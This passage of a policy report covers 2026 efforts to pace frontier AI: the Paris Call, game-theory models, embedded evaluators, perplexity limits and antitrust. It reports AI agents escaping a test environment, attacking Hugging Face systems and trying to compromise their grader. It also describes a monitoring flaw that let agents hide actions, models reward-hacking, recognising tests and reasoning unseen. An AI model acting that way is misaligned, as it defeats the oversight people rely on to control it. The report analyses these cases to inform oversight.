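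The institute's main complaint is that the accord spells out what companies must do but not what the government may do. It leaves open whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, and whether officials could respond to a bad one with another export control. A new developer that never signed would not be bound by the promises, at least until a court treated them as an industry standard. The accord missed a chance to replace the improvisation of June with known rules for government action.

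### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9 and includes promises by governments as well as companies. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), which takes its list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office, also includes four research and campaign groups.

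Developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, build ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and plan secure channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

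The most practical idea is a shared public collection of test results. Signers agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and the tests would cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each company now chooses its own tests and how to report them, which makes it hard to tell whether one model is more dangerous than another. A common format would make models easier to compare and gaps in a company's testing easier to spot.

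*International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French presidency gave no timetable and no penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). The record of the Seoul commitments supports his view.

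In the EU, the AI Act already gives regulators the power to enforce similar duties, so the Paris Call adds little there. It could matter more in countries such as Canada, if their governments follow it with laws. Its reach is also limited because, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The US treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, but his government has so far preferred an accord with American companies.

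## Can competing developers agree to slow down?

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause mainly because it expected less careful rivals to overtake any company that stopped alone. An agreement among competing companies could solve that problem. What it would need depends on how much a company gains by racing while the others wait.

Suppose two developers each choose between waiting for safety work to catch up and racing ahead. The payoffs in the table are invented and count safety as well as profit.

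| One developer's choice | Payoff if the rival waits | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if winning is worth little | 2 | 1 |
| Race, if winning is worth a lot | 4 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 2 and waiting is worth 3 when both wait, a developer that expects its rival to wait will wait too. It races only because it fears the rival will. If p is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so waiting is better whenever p is above one half. It is therefore enough for each developer to promise to wait as long as the other does, provided each can verify that the other is keeping the promise.

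If the payoff from racing alone is 4, racing is better whatever the rival does. With verification alone, each company could see the other break its promise but would still have a reason to race. The agreement also needs a penalty greater than 1, so that the payoff from racing alone falls below 3.

The heads of the leading American companies mostly talk as if racing alone were worth 2. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman complain of making costly safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Verification would address that complaint. President Trump talks as if racing alone were worth 4. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected a slowdown in September. People who want to ban superintelligence think even a lone winner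 would lose control of what it built, so they consider winning worth little or nothing.

The companies' behaviour doesn't show which case applies, because a developer that expects its rivals to race will race in both. Their statements aren't entirely consistent either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) includes, in a list of complaints about Anthropic, the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which sounds much more like a payoff of 4.

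### From a staff statement to a plan

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

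Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta signed the call for international coordination, but the signers did not fully agree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped companies would design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

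That same month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hundreds of them attacked systems at Hugging Face and tried to compromise the system grading them. The law firm Holland & Knight calls it the first verifiable case of a major AI company losing control of its model during a structured evaluation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down AI development. The first is an incident in which a group of AI agents hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He argues that agents with similar aims and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His second reason is that AI's growing role in building AI had sped up progress drastically since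 about the summer.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he expects an extra year or two to be very useful.

His September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals that day.

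By the end of November, when Amodei announced a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, he was putting more emphasis on legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the law he wants. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that developers could pass only with matching improvements in safety, though Amodei suggests no values for them. Such a law would provide the penalty that a voluntary agreement lacks, and would apply before a model's release, a period that most current rules barely cover.

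### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to make promises verifiable. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei writes that they could check whether a company follows the training and security practices it claims to. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. But evaluators can reassure a rival only if they are free to publish what they find.

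OpenAI tested a limited version before Amodei's essay. From July 21 to August 11, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, staff accompanied both researchers on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. The researchers found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the repairs.

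METR got much better terms from Anthropic in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company laptops, office space, and access to internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. No other evaluator has this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluator, and those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

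The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down would have good reason to trust METR's findings more.

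On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access.

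Even with good terms of access, a small team can read only part of what a large company produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The AI evaluators are also there by invitation, without the legal authority that bank examiners have.

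### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Amodei's main worry about speed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. A waiting period gives staff time to study a new model before it influences its successor. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

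Anthropic's own wait lasts 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with the same exemption for safety work, and to let a qualified agency extend it.

The effect of a wait depends on how often new models appear. If a company trained a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would add at most 12% to each cycle and a 90-day wait at most 75%. The real delay would be smaller, because staff and older models keep working during the wait. But the wait also limits the number of cycles per year. Even if training took no time, there could be only about 26 cycles a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

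Fourteen days is therefore a weak limit at today's pace of development and would matter mostly if that pace became far faster. Neither version limits how much better each model can be than the last. A developer could also train a series of models that each fell just short of "much more capable", so an agency would have to measure improvement from a fixed starting point.

### A limit on capability

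OpenAI proposes limiting how capable models become. Altman and Brockman want evolving limits on how far even a perfectly aligned AI can exceed human intelligence, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI wants the test for the first limit to be whether people can still monitor the model.

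The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts three words in turn, and gives the words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among four words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. (Real models predict tokens, which can be parts of words.)

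Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which would be 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on the company's own code. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone, such as a better way of monitoring models than reading the reasoning they write out. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has not proposed a value or a date for the first limit.

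A limit like this doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will come next. It also accounts for more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power would not. Pachocki thinks AI could rapidly produce many such methods as early as 2027.

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

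| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. OpenAI's longer record also supports Kaplan. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being released almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training.

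Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would lead them to use more reinforcement learning. If that training rewards the wrong things, models can learn to seek high scores or pursue unintended aims. In Anthropic's tests, models with more pretraining have shown less misalignment, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan accepts that the stronger models may be better at recognising tests, and that they can reason more without writing it down. This hidden reasoning is a good argument for OpenAI's focus on monitoring.

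The two companies disagree less than they appear to in this exchange. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies, and he wants to use it alongside other measurements. Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks run after all training with tests of whether models can evade monitoring, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before models help build their successors. A limit on both perplexity and a capability benchmark would have covered GPT-4.5 and o3. A limit based only on computing power looks worse than a limit on either of those measures because, as Kaplan disclosed, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train than the 10^26 threshold in California's law.

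A harder problem is that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model can reach, since some text is unpredictable. If the lowest possible value on OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the error that could still be removed. Near that minimum, small drops in perplexity could mean large jumps in ability, so developers would have to set successive limits ever closer together without knowing how close was enough.

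### Antitrust law

On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They cite the July staff statement and the executives' public replies to Amodei on September 12 as evidence of an agreement.

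American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose, including agreements that only restrict output. Courts judge other kinds of cooperation by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow development could fall into the first category, where a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. A joint investment in safety research would be much easier to defend if each company still chose its own timetable. An existing law gives some research collaborations partial protection.

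The lawsuit looks weak on its facts so far. Executives can publicly support an idea without agreeing to act on it. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was still collecting its data when Amodei called for a slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The plaintiffs would have a much better case against a signed agreement with limits and penalties.

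Amodei asked the government to mediate or waive the antitrust rules for some kinds of coordination. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting. Each position makes sense for different measures. A company can admit evaluators or publish its perplexity without any agreement with its rivals. But if the payoff for racing alone is 4, the companies need a penalty, and it would have to come from a government, because a group of competitors that punishes a member for producing too much is close to the textbook definition of a cartel.

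### Can anyone verify a slowdown?

One way to slow progress is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Companies could try to get around such a limit by relabeling that work as safety research or product development. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a deliberately strict definition that counts some harmless work as capabilities work in order to miss as little as possible of the work that speeds up AI. It excludes activities that use little computing power. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but it would leave the company no computing power set aside for safety research.

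Imperfect verification also raises the penalty that an agreement needs. In the example where racing alone is worth 4, a developer gains 1 by cheating. The penalty then has to be greater than 2 if evaluators catch half of all cheating, and greater than 10 if they catch a tenth. Good access for evaluators can partly substitute for heavy fines, so a government that can't impose enormous fines has to insist on better access.

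### Would Chinese developers overtake?

An American slowdown would not bind developers in China. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, and wants to protect that lead with controls on chip exports and stronger measures against the theft and copying of models.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that American companies would lose less of their lead by slowing down than it might seem. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. They learn from American models' answers, published research and methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. But this delay would not slow development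 inside the American companies, so it would do little to reduce the risks of using new models internally.

Limits on computing power would slow development and reduce the United States' lead. But each step up in ability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last. If that multiple were ten, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose only about 0.3 of a step. These estimates describe how Chinese developers work now, but a long American slowdown would give them a strong reason to depend less on the United States.

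An agreement that included China would be safer, but Amodei's plan makes one harder to reach because it asks China to cooperate while trying to keep China behind. In Chinese state media, the Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China Daily compared it to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The American and Chinese governments have since made some progress, including a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei has welcomed. A hotline is useful in an emergency but doesn't let either government verify what the other is doing.

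### Does pacing protect the leading companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier developers lets established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers that can't afford as many lawyers. He also complains that Amodei's plan for aligning AI includes no plan for aligning the officials who would control it.

Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which spares small ones until they catch up. Whether the law protects the leaders depends on the kind of rule. A fixed limit on capability hurts the leading company most, because its rivals can keep going until they reach the same limit. A rule that slows everyone by the same proportion mostly preserves the companies' current ranking. OpenAI's proposal is therefore less open to the objection that it protects the leaders than Amodei's waiting period is, as long as the leaders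 don't also decide when to raise the limit.

### Is pacing too weak?

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

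The point about authoritarian states is an argument against pausing unilaterally. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, but Amodei has not clearly answered. If he would still refuse, his case against pausing depends on his belief that companies can build AI safely, and METR did not find Anthropic's evidence for that convincing.

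In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett earlier proposed one option between pacing and an indefinite pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and pause together when a model fails. This gives each pause a definite trigger, but it depends on tests that can now take longer than the gap between models.

A complete halt to frontier training would be easier to define than a slowdown, because nobody would have to separate safety research from capabilities research. But companies would give up more under a halt, and a company that secretly kept training could gain a longer lead. A halt would therefore need heavier penalties than a slowdown, along with inspections in every country able to train a frontier model.
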